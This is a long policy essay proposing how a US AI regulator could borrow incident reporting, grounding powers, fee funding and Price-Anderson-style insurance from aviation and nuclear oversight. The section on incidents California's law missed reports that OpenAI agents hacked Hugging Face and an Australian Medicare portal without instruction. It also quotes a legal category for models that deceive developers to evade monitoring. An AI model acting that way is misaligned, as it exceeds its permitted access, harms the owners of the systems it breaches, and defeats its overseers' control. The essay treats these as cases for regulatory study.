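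The production limit probably mattered more to Boeing than the fines, since the company receives most of an aircraft's price on delivery. The FAA also tied the limit to quality improvements instead of a fixed date. An AI agency could similarly hold up a developer's next release until the developer had fixed the process that let a dangerous model through.

The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision of its factory workers, but also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with its records of removed parts. The FAA might have been less blunt if it had investigated itself. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Systemic failures led to a door plug flying off a Boeing 737* (2025) reported that Boeing and the FAA had both improved their training and processes by the time of the hearing, though board officials wanted them to get better at identifying manufacturing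 risks. Particle News' *NTSB Finds Manufacturing and Oversight Failures Behind Alaska Airlines Door Plug Blowout* reported that Boeing and its supplier had also begun to redesign the plug with a backup to hold it in place.

Michigan Public (2025) reported that even one of the four bolts could have prevented the accident. Investigators never found out who closed the plug. Boeing's security cameras had recorded over the relevant video, and the aircraft's cockpit recorder, which kept only the last two hours of sound, had recorded over the accident. Congress has since required airliners to carry recorders that keep 25 hours.

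### What nuclear plants report, and what Three Mile Island changed

The NRC hears about far smaller events. A plant's owner must call the agency within an hour of declaring an emergency, within four hours of an automatic shutdown of a running reactor, and within eight hours of some less urgent problems, such as a fault that could have disabled a safety system. A written report on the causes usually follows within 60 days. The NRC publishes these reports, and hardly any involve an injury. Owners must report when a layer of protection fails, so the agency can learn from the failure while the other layers are still working.

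Reports are useful only if someone understands them. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core was undamaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, warned colleagues that operators at similar plants needed new instructions. The company had still not sent them 18 months later, when the same sequence destroyed much of the core at Three Mile Island. The NRC had also known about the Davis-Besse event but had not recognised its importance.

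After Three Mile Island, the NRC set up an office to look for patterns in reports from all plants. It installed direct telephone lines from control rooms to an operations centre staffed day and night, required every shift to have an engineer available to advise the operators, and made companies prepare emergency plans for the area within about ten miles of each plant. Later it required operators to train on simulators that matched their own control rooms. In the weeks after the accident, the owners of the other operating Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut them down for changes under NRC orders, which was much like grounding a type of aircraft.

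### The industry's own inspectors

After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies realized that one operator's accident could turn the public against all of them. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends a team that includes staff from other plants to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The ratings are not public, but the companies' chief executives hear about each other's results, and the industry's insurer charges less for plants that do well. INPO also tells every plant about events elsewhere and checks that they have acted on the lessons.

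In the opinion piece *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), Akhil Bhardwaj recommends this approach to AI companies and writes that the largest firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another". That gives them good reason to share what they learn, but INPO has never worked alone. It criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the owner's board, and the company's president resigned. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of INPO, concluded that its influence depended on the NRC's power to act when persuasion failed.

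Most of INPO's founders were also local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so a utility lost no business by teaching another how to run a plant. An AI developer that explained its safety methods might reveal how it trained its model, and it could gain customers from a rival's accident. An industry body could still circulate warnings about attacks that work on several companies' models, but an AI agency should not rely on such a body to discipline its members.

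### Two AI incidents that California's law missed

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI system had hacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, without anyone telling it to. OpenAI called this an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI says its AI technology acted on its own* (2026).

An earlier incident occurred in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website with statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in September by emailing an agency's general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long". The dates come from a BBC report that the forum user SeekAndFind (2026) reposted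 as *Australia launches urgent review after OpenAI program hacks government health portal*. The data was private but not sensitive, and experts thought the site was poorly protected.

Neither hack is known to have hurt anyone. In aviation they would be near misses, which investigators value because they get the lesson without the deaths. But California's SB 53, the only American state law on frontier AI incidents in force at the time, mostly covers deaths and injuries. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists what counts as a "critical safety incident":

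- someone steals, changes or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the item on deception can apply before anyone is harmed, and it requires a judgement about whether a risk is catastrophic. State officials said the Hugging Face hack did not meet the threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A month after disclosing the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez,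 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

### What AI companies must report, and to whom

New York and Illinois have passed laws based on California's. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three laws define catastrophic risk in almost the same way, so the newer ones may have the same gap. The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to do so.

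| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | State emergency management agency | 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
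| EU code of practice | European AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Published July 2025; the EU could enforce the underlying law from August 2026 |

SB 53, as published on Counsel Stack, also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but this report goes to the police or another suitable authority. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* explains that a large developer that fails to report in New York can face a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations.

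The European code covers more incidents than the state laws do, and none of its categories requires 50 casualties. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Its cybersecurity wording might have covered an attack like the one on Hugging Face, though that wording is mainly about breaches that involve the developer's own model or computers.

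The public does not know how many reports California has received. SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing anonymous yearly summaries until January 2027. The first summary may have little in it, because the state thought the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold. The expert report that preceded the law suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those in aviation and medicine, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's New Roadmap for Frontier AI Policy*. Confidentiality protects details that would help an attacker, but another developer with the same weakness may never learn of it. An AI agency could publish the lessons of an incident without revealing the attack method, as NASA publishes reports without names.

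Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) describes a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan that would lower the threshold in California's law from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. The lower threshold alone would not have covered either hack. The bill would also require companies to disclose losses of control. That requirement would have been more useful in 2026, when companies disclosed dozens of them.

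Congress could go further and copy the NRC, for which the failure of a safeguard is enough to require a report. One author in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events they will report. It would be better for the agency to write the list, since a developer could leave out embarrassing events. The list could include an agent reaching a computer it had no permission to use, a monitoring system going down while a powerful model was running, and a tester finding a reliable way past a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons.

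This would produce many more reports, and the Davis-Besse event of 1977 shows why someone needs to be responsible for reading them. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists how to sort incident reports among California's main early decisions, and recommends that the state make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A federal agency could at least receive all the reports in one place. All three state laws let developers follow an equivalent federal standard instead, so Congress could replace several reports with one.

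### Do aviation's methods fit AI?

In one respect, an AI incident should be easier to investigate than a plane crash. A developer that hosts its own model can record every instruction the model received and every action it took. Unlike a crashed aircraft, the same model can also run again under the same conditions, hundreds of times if necessary, and investigators can change one thing at a time to see what caused the behaviour.

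But the developer has to keep the records, and for longer than a cockpit recorder did in 2024. Customers may object, because the records contain their private conversations and business secrets. Someone also has to look at the records, because all the deadlines in the state laws run from when a developer discovers or identifies an incident. OpenAI could have taken two months to notice the Australian hack and still met a 72-hour deadline. An AI agency would need to require monitoring as well as prompt reports.

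Unlike plane crashes, many AI harms are not single events that someone can report. If a chatbot gave millions of people slightly worse medical advice, researchers might have to compare groups of users to detect the harm, as they do to find rare side effects of a medicine. Deliberate misuse poses a different problem because the person responsible will hide it. When an air crash appears to be a crime, the NTSB lets the FBI take the lead. An AI agency would need a similar agreement with the police, but it should still study how the criminal got past the model's safeguards.

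Confidential reporting needs more adaptation. NASA's system attracts pilots because it protects their licences, but AI researchers have no licences to lose. They are more likely to fear being fired, or sued for revealing company secrets, so an AI version would have to protect them from their employers. The Illinois law begins to do this by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal channel and to tell employees each month what has happened to their reports. But other companies get no warning from reports that stay inside one company. A body with no power to punish anyone, such as a national laboratory, could collect reports from the whole industry.

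Companies that report incidents may need some protection too. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the Hugging Face hack and subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued, saying that the company's lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. A lawsuit is appropriate if OpenAI was careless, but other developers will have noticed that the company was sued four months after it disclosed the hack in July. Congress could encourage disclosure by reducing penalties for accidental failures that a company reports quickly, while keeping full penalties for concealment.

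A lawsuit is also a poor way to find causes. Prosecutors look for violations by one company and have no reason to ask whether regulators overlooked a warning. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022, was closer to an NTSB for computer security. It brought together officials and industry experts to study major incidents, and in 2024 it published a highly critical report on Microsoft's security. But it could not compel anyone to give evidence, and some of its members worked for companies in the industry it studied. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

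An AI investigation board should therefore have its own legal powers, including the right to demand logs and a copy of the model involved. It should be separate from the agency that approves models, because one of its jobs would be to identify models the agency should not have approved. The board could be small, since the NTSB covers every kind of transport with about 400 employees.

### Grounding a model and recalling its weights

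A developer can switch off a hosted model much faster than airlines can ground a fleet, because every customer reaches it through the developer's computers or those of a few partners. The developer can also withdraw a single feature, as the developer of the invented model Heron did with fine-tuning. The legal power to order a shutdown is less developed. A 2025 amendment to the draft of SB 53 would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut down a model they controlled, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Bauer-Kahan's bill would let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency.

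Deciding when to switch the model back on would be harder. After the door-plug accident, airlines could inspect their aircraft one by one and return the sound ones to service. But all copies of a model have the same weights, so they share the same flaws. The developer has to retrain the model or put a better filter around it, and then show that the fix works.

During a shutdown, hospitals, companies and government offices might be unable to do work that depended on the model. Officials who expected this disruption might hesitate to order a shutdown, as the NRC did with the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in 2001. The agency could make shutdowns less disruptive by requiring each developer to keep an older approved model ready and practise switching to it.

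None of this works for an open-weight model. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model, and about a week later someone posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies remained available. Hatz reports that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Incident reports are also weaker for these models, because the developer cannot see how people use them. Under New York's law, when an outsider has modified a model, the developer's report may describe the limits of what the developer knows (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

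An agency should therefore decide separately whether to allow the publication of weights, and require stronger evidence for it than for a hosted release. It could require a developer to offer the model as a hosted service for several months first, which would give the agency a record of real incidents while the developer could still switch the model off. The delay would frustrate researchers who need the weights, including some who work on safety, so the agency could give them earlier access under supervision. If the agency learned of a danger after publication, it could order American websites and cloud companies to stop offering the model. That would stop casual users but not a criminal who already had a copy.

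### Models from other countries

Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries accept each other's certificates for aircraft that meet agreed minimum standards. The FAA also has agreements with other regulators that let it rely on much of their work when it approves a foreign design, but it can still refuse approval. China's C919 airliner has carried passengers domestically since 2023, but American airlines cannot operate it because the FAA has not certified it. The FAA also judges other countries' regulators. In 2021 it found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international standards, and until 2023 it barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States.

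An AI agency could treat foreign hosted services the same way and require approval before they are sold to American customers. Open-weight models are harder to keep out because they do not pass through customs and users do not need a contract with the developer. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap holds, blocking a dangerous American model might delay public access to the same ability by only a few months.

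Such a delay can still be useful. If a new model could find serious flaws in widely used software, three months would give companies some time to repair them. The agency could also test foreign open-weight models without permission, since anyone can download them. The FAA could not test the C919 this way, because it would need the manufacturer's data. The government would at least learn from these tests which defences it needed.

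In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a broader solution, an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies by checking whether each country's regulation met a shared standard. Member countries would refuse to import goods that depended on AI from uncertified countries, and would not sell those countries the specialised chips needed to train advanced models. The plan drew on the international body that audits national aviation regulators.

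The proposal gives governments a reason to regulate their own developers, including those in China, which the United States cannot regulate. But it would only work if the countries with the most important markets and chip factories joined, and the trade penalties would hurt some of those countries. It also deals better with future models than with existing ones. A country that lost its certificate could find it harder to train new models, but anyone could keep using the weights its companies had already published.

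## Paying for the agency and for accidents

An AI agency would need money for examiners, test laboratories and an investigation board, and someone would have to compensate the victims if a dangerous model got past them. Airline passengers pay for most of the FAA's work, while the NRC charges the companies it regulates. Congress requires nuclear plant owners to share the cost of one another's accidents, and some writers want the same rule for AI developers.

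### Ticket taxes

The federal tax on a $300 fare for a nonstop domestic flight is $27.80, which is 7.5 percent of the fare plus $5.30 for the flight. The money goes into the Airport and Airway Trust Fund, along with taxes on international travel, cargo and fuel. According to the FAA's *Airport and Airway Trust Fund (AATF) Fact Sheet* (2026), the fund supplied 93 percent of the agency's regular budget in 2025, or $19.5 billion. General tax revenue supplied the other $1.4 billion. The share from general revenue can rise sharply when people fly less, and in 2022, after the pandemic, it was about 30 percent.

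Aircraft makers pay the FAA almost nothing for certification. In 2025 the FAA collected $11.3 million in fees for certification and foreign repair stations, compared with a budget of $1.8 billion for safety oversight and certification.

So Boeing cannot pressure the FAA by withholding money, and it cannot pay for a faster review. But it employs the designees who do much of the review work, which probably gives it more influence than a fee would.

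### How the NRC bills the companies it regulates

By law, the NRC must recover nearly all of its budget, excluding the cost of certain work, from applicants and licensees. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) gives the amounts.

| Source of the NRC's 2026 budget | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fees from licensees | $630.6 million | 65% |
| Charges for reviews, inspections and other specific work | $188.2 million | 19% |
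| Taxpayers, for excluded work | $152.6 million | 16% |

The NRC sets its hourly rate by dividing the cost of its reviewers, managers and offices by the hours its staff spend directly on safety work. In 2026 that was $788.9 million divided by 2.34 million hours, or $337 an hour. The rate rose from $318 the year before, mainly because people left the agency, which spread the overheads over fewer hours. Companies developing advanced reactors pay $154 an hour for some activities, because Congress took the overheads out of their rate.

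The NRC also charges an annual fee of $5.554 million for each operating power reactor, which pays for research, rule-writing and other work that it does not do for any one plant.

In 2015 the GAO estimated that developing a new reactor design and getting it certified would cost a company up to $1.5 billion, including $50 million to $75 million paid to the NRC. At today's full rate, $75 million would buy about 222,000 hours, or a year's work from 150 people. The same hours would cost $34 million at the reduced rate.

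Hourly billing gives the agency little financial reason to hurry, and applicants have reason to resent questions that add to their bill. The 2026 rule therefore caps the total charge for many reviews. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* quotes the agency's announcement that applicants will now know their maximum bill in advance. A difficult review can still cost more than the cap. Annual fees cover whatever the other charges don't, so owners of existing plants could end up paying for a new applicant's overrun.

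### Drug companies pay for speed

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their applications. The fee for a new drug with clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. In return, the FDA agrees to deadlines. The money let it hire hundreds of reviewers, and the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

The FDA negotiates these terms with the industry every five years and regularly reports to companies on how it used their fees and whether it met its deadlines. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that this weakens the agency and gives companies leverage over it. The institute cites a 2022 estimate that fees fund 65 percent of the FDA's work. That figure seems to describe drug regulation, since fees cover a little under half of the whole agency's budget.

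Deadlines may also reduce safety. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data.

| Work | Who mostly pays | What the payer gets |
|---|---|---|
| FAA certification | Passengers, through ticket taxes | Nothing that affects a particular review |
| NRC licensing and inspection | Reactor owners and applicants | A limit on some bills, but no negotiated deadlines |
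| FDA drug review | Drug companies | Faster decisions, and a role in negotiating the terms |

AI developers would value deadlines more than drug companies do, because AI products go out of date so quickly. Congress could set both the fees and the deadlines by law, so that the agency would not have to bargain with the companies it regulates.

### Five developers instead of 95 reactors

Suppose Congress gave an AI agency $200 million a year, twice what the draft House bill implies for CAISI, and told it to charge five frontier developers by the NRC's method. If the agency kept the NRC's proportions, taxpayers would pay $31 million, charges for specific work would bring in $39 million, and annual fees would bring in $130 million. If the developers split the charges and fees equally, each would pay about $26 million in annual fees and $8 million for work on its own models, or about $34 million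 in all.

A large developer could easily afford that. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the FRONTIER Act's threshold for continuing assessments, it would be less than 1 percent of revenue. For a company that only just met the $500 million test in Anthropic's framework, it would be almost 7 percent. The agency could charge smaller developers less, as the NRC plans to do for small reactors.

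The harder problem is what happens when one payer leaves.

| | NRC, 95 power reactors | AI agency, 5 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee for each | $5.55 million | $26.0 million |
| Share of the group's annual fees | 1.1% | 20% |
| Annual fee if one leaves | $5.61 million | $32.5 million |
| Increase for the rest | 1% | 25% |

If a developer went bankrupt, merged with a rival or stopped training frontier models, the agency would have to charge the others more or cut its budget by about a sixth, even though designing tests and running a laboratory would cost nearly as much for four developers as for five. The NRC has had a mild version of this problem. When Connecticut took over the regulation of radioactive materials within its borders, the NRC lost about 100 of its 2,300 materials licensees, which helped push up fees for the rest.

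The NRC depends more on individual payers than the table suggests, because many companies own several reactors. Constellation, the largest operator, runs 21 reactors and so pays more than a fifth of the annual fees. But Constellation cannot move a reactor abroad, and if it closed one, it would lose the income from its electricity.

If the agency could suspend a developer's approvals, the developer could not simply refuse to pay a bill it objected to, but it could complain to Congress. Congress has already limited reactor owners' annual fee, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level plus inflation. Because so few developers would pay fees, one influential developer might be able to win a similar limit, and the agency's leaders would know this when they decided whether to block its next model.

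A tax on AI companies' revenue would be steadier than equal fees. If one developer failed, many of its customers would move to another and their payments would be taxed there, much as passengers of a bankrupt airline pay ticket tax when they fly with another. A reserve worth a year's spending would cover the gap in the meantime. Congress could also use general revenue, since $200 million is less than 1 percent of the FAA's budget. The government does not need developers' money to run an agency of this size, so the case for charging them is that they create the risk.

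### The credit-rating problem

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy responded to the FINRA-style proposals. They compared AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that wanted to sell a bundle of mortgages chose an agency to rate it, and could go to another if it expected a better rating. The agencies gave their highest ratings to many investments that soon collapsed.

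FINRA tries to avoid such conflicts by giving public members a majority on its board. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note a continuing worry that these members' interests may change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

One proposal would separate three jobs and fund each separately: defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, building the testing tools, and evaluating models. AI companies would not fund the definitions, but they could pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through an existing engineering body such as MLCommons, which runs industry benchmarks.

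The credit-rating comparison fits the auditors in the White House Accord well, because each company chooses its own. It fits compulsory fees less well, because a reactor owner that dislikes an NRC finding cannot hire a different regulator. In the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors, the plants also could not choose who inspected them, and a central fund paid the auditors.

Keeping industry money out of the standards is still a sensible precaution, though the NRC doesn't go that far. The annual fees it charges industry help pay for writing rules, although taxpayers cover $19.2 million of work to prepare its rules and methods for advanced reactors. In the $200 million example, the taxpayers' $31 million would pay for about 90 people at the NRC's average cost per employee, which should be enough to write and update the standards without money from developers.

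### Competing with AI companies for staff

At the same average cost, the whole $200 million would pay for about 575 people. That is a reasonable number for overseeing five companies, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect skilled testers to be the scarcest resource because so many now work in private industry.

The NRC's 2026 budget allows about $228,000 in salary and benefits for each employee who works directly on safety. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. Many people would not take a pay cut that large. Some would accept much less to work for the public, and a regulator can offer them access to several companies' unreleased models, which no developer can.

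Ordinary federal pay rules would widen the gap, because they limit most civil servants' salaries to a little under $200,000. But Congress lets the SEC and the banking regulators set their own pay scales, and it lets the FDA pay some scientists as much as $400,000. If an AI agency paid 100 specialists $400,000 a year more than the NRC's average, its budget would rise by $40 million, or $8 million for each of the five developers. A slow or incompetent review could cost the developers far more.

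### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, utilities were reluctant to build nuclear plants because one accident could bankrupt them and insurers would cover only part of the risk. In response, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. At first, private insurers provided $60 million of cover for a large plant and the government promised up to $500 million more. As the number of reactors grew, Congress replaced the government's promise with payments from the industry. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

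| Layer | Who pays | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | A pool of insurance companies, to which each plant's owner pays premiums | $500 million for each site |
| Pooled payments | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme | About $158 million a reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge, if a court finds that claims may exceed the first two layers | The same owners | About $7.9 million a reactor, or $750 million in total |
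| Anything more | Nobody automatically; Congress must consider further relief | No set amount |

If an accident caused $10 billion of damage to the public, insurers would pay the first $500 million. The Congressional Research Service (2025) explains that the rest is divided equally among all large power reactors, so owners would pay $100 million for each reactor, including those hundreds of miles from the accident. Owners pay nothing toward this share beforehand. The private insurance that covers the first $500 million costs an average of $1.5 million a year for each site.

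In the most serious accidents, the plant's owner must also give up most of its legal defences, so victims do not need to prove that the owner was careless. But liability is capped at a little over $16 billion. Beyond that, Congress has committed only to deciding whether more help is needed, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the government as the third layer of the scheme.

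The scheme worked well after Three Mile Island. Insurers had money ready by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area, and they advanced living expenses to evacuated families. They paid about $71 million, roughly half of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No American accident has yet drawn on the pooled layer. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has exceeded 10 trillion yen, or roughly $70 billion, several times the American cap.

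European countries also share the cost in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, under which private insurance covers at least €700 million, the country concerned at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million.

### Applying Price-Anderson to AI

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) makes the fullest case for copying this system. Trout was an independent researcher at the time and now works for an AI insurance company. The paper proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", meaning events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be liable even if it had not been careless, and victims could not sue anyone else, such as the company that used the model. The law would cap what the developer owed and require it to carry insurance.

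Trout gives several reasons for compulsory insurance. A company can lose no more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does not make it careful enough about disasters whose damage would exceed that amount. The developers that move fastest may also be those that most underestimate the danger. Insurance premiums make them pay for a distant risk this year.

Insurers might also make developers safer, though they do not always manage this in other industries. Competing insurers often hesitate to fund safety research because their rivals would benefit too. Trout expects AI insurers to pool their money, as nuclear insurers do, which would mostly solve this problem. The nuclear insurance pool employs engineers who inspect plants. Another insurer, owned jointly by the plant owners, requires its members to belong to INPO, the industry's inspection body. An AI insurer could similarly refuse to cover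 a developer that ignored its inspectors.

Trout later changed part of this argument. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be unable to pay for the harm they caused. The case for insurance then depends more on other problems, such as overconfident founders, competition for market share, and the damage that one company's accident could do to the whole industry's reputation. Trout still wants compulsory insurance, but only for catastrophes, and ideally from a single specialised insurer that the developers own jointly. The proposal would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone.

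Private insurers offer far less cover than this. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites reports that OpenAI can get only about $300 million. More than 60 insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. The insurers cannot see how their customers use AI, they have little data on how often it causes losses, and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once.

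The pooled layer would also be much weaker with five members than with 95. To match the nuclear pool's $15 billion, each developer would have to promise $3 billion. Trout mentions a cap of $200 billion, above which further increases would probably not make developers more careful. Each developer would have to promise $40 billion to reach that level, and a smaller one could go bankrupt trying to pay. A proposal in Lawfare would make frontier companies jointly liable for whatever the responsible company could not pay. This would give them a strong reason to watch one another, but one disaster could also bankrupt several of them.

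Government money would therefore have to fill much of the gap, as it did in 1957. CSIS recommends preparing a federal backstop but introducing it in stages, and collecting better data on AI incidents first. That order makes sense because, without the data, neither the government nor insurers would know what to charge.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

A cap on liability saves the industry money by leaving victims or taxpayers to bear losses above the cap. *Inadequate Accident Insurance*, by the anti-nuclear campaign group Clamshell Alliance, calls the nuclear limit "clearly a subsidy". Its figures are out of date, but the limit is a subsidy. The size of that subsidy is uncertain because nobody knows how likely a very large accident is. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 a year per reactor, and other estimates are much higher.

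Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap set well above what developers could pay themselves, with insurance behind it, would leave victims better off than they are now. This is true for a developer with $20 billion in assets, but a $200 billion cap would excuse a developer that could pay $500 billion from up to $300 billion of the damage. The cap should therefore limit only what a developer owes for other companies' accidents, or be high enough that even the richest developer gains little from it.

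If Congress offers a cap, it can ask for something in return. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests security requirements, more transparency, or payments that fund programmes to deal with disruption from AI.

The law would also have to define which events qualify. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Even the nuclear definition proved hard to meet, since the NRC decided that Three Mile Island was not serious enough to trigger the rule that takes away a plant owner's legal defences.

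### Losses too large to insure

No insurance fund could compensate people for a disaster that killed most of humanity, and a lawsuit afterwards would be pointless, so any financial incentive has to work beforehand. The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that when an AI system causes a smaller harm, courts should add punitive damages if the same failure could have led to an uninsurable harm. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that this would require a major change in the law and that courts would make erratic guesses about the risk.

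Trout would instead have developers pay the government a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. The government's original nuclear scheme also charged fees, but it based them on a plant's power output, so an owner could not lower them by running the plant more safely. The AI risk estimates would come from regular surveys of experts. Each expert would also predict how the others would answer, and the government would pay more for answers that proved more common than the experts had predicted. In theory, this rewards honesty even when nobody can check whether an answer is right. The fees would help pay for safety research.

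The method might make experts honest, but it cannot give them knowledge they lack. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion. The fee for a training run should be $10 million if the run has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the disaster, and $1 billion if the chance is one in 1,000. Experts could honestly disagree by that much, and their estimate would determine whether the fee was a minor expense or a serious obstacle. An agency should not let a developer train a dangerous model just because the developer has paid the fee.

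### When a user causes the harm

Price-Anderson covers accidents caused by theft or sabotage. A plant's owner controls the site and employs guards, so it is reasonable to make the owner responsible for keeping attackers out. An AI developer, by contrast, may have hundreds of millions of customers, some of whom will try to misuse the model. Insurers also generally want losses to be random, which is the first criterion in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), and losses caused by a determined attacker are not.

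Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes the opposite approach to Trout. Developers could volunteer for certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees, and in return they would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. *Liability for Misuse of Models* points out that they would still be liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if it escaped from a company's test environment and defrauded people.

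Ball's plan gives developers a strong reason to accept oversight, but it would remove liability where two of Amodei's four risks, cyberattacks and biological weapons, are most likely to cause harm. Victims could still sue the attacker, who could rarely afford to compensate them. Contracts cannot protect these victims either. The Institute for Law & AI (2025), in its comments on a draft report by a California working group on frontier AI, supports letting developers and users divide liability between themselves by contract, but makes an exception for harm to outsiders, who never had a chance to negotiate.

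Congress could decide who pays for a disaster based on how hard the model was to misuse. The agency would already have to describe the attackers that a model's safeguards must defeat, such as five skilled people with three months and $100,000. If attackers no more capable than that used the model to cause a disaster, the developer would pay, whether or not it held a certificate. If a foreign intelligence service had spent a year getting past the safeguards, the shared fund would pay. Investigators would need the developer's logs to tell which had happened. For an open-weight model there might be no logs, and a foreign company that published one might never have paid into the fund.

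## Protecting the agency from political control and industry influence

An AI agency would eventually have to delay a model that the president wanted released or that a company had spent billions of dollars building. Congress used to protect some regulators from such pressure by limiting the president's power to fire their leaders. After a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, Congress probably cannot do that for an agency that can block a model.

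### Five commissioners or one administrator

| | NRC | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five commissioners | One administrator |
| Place in government | Outside any department | Inside the Department of Transportation |
| Term | Five years, ending at different times | Five years |
| Party balance | No more than three from one party | No rule |
| When the president may fire a leader, according to statute | For inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | At any time |
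| White House review of major rules | Since 2025 | Since 1981 |

A new president would find it hard to take over the NRC quickly, because most of the commissioners would still be serving their terms. The limit on the reasons for firing them, known as for-cause removal, let a commissioner vote against a licence without losing the job. Frank Pallone, a senior House Democrat, said Congress had wanted to protect the agency "from the whims of any President" (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner*, 2025).

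The NRC was never fully protected from political control. Stein points out in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* that presidents have always picked commissioners to make the rules stricter or looser, and that the White House reviews the agency's budget. The president also chooses the chairman. Geiger (2026) recounts in *The transformation of the NRC* that President Jimmy Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie as chairman after Three Mile Island, and that President Ronald Reagan reappointed him in 1981, apparently because licensing had become too slow.

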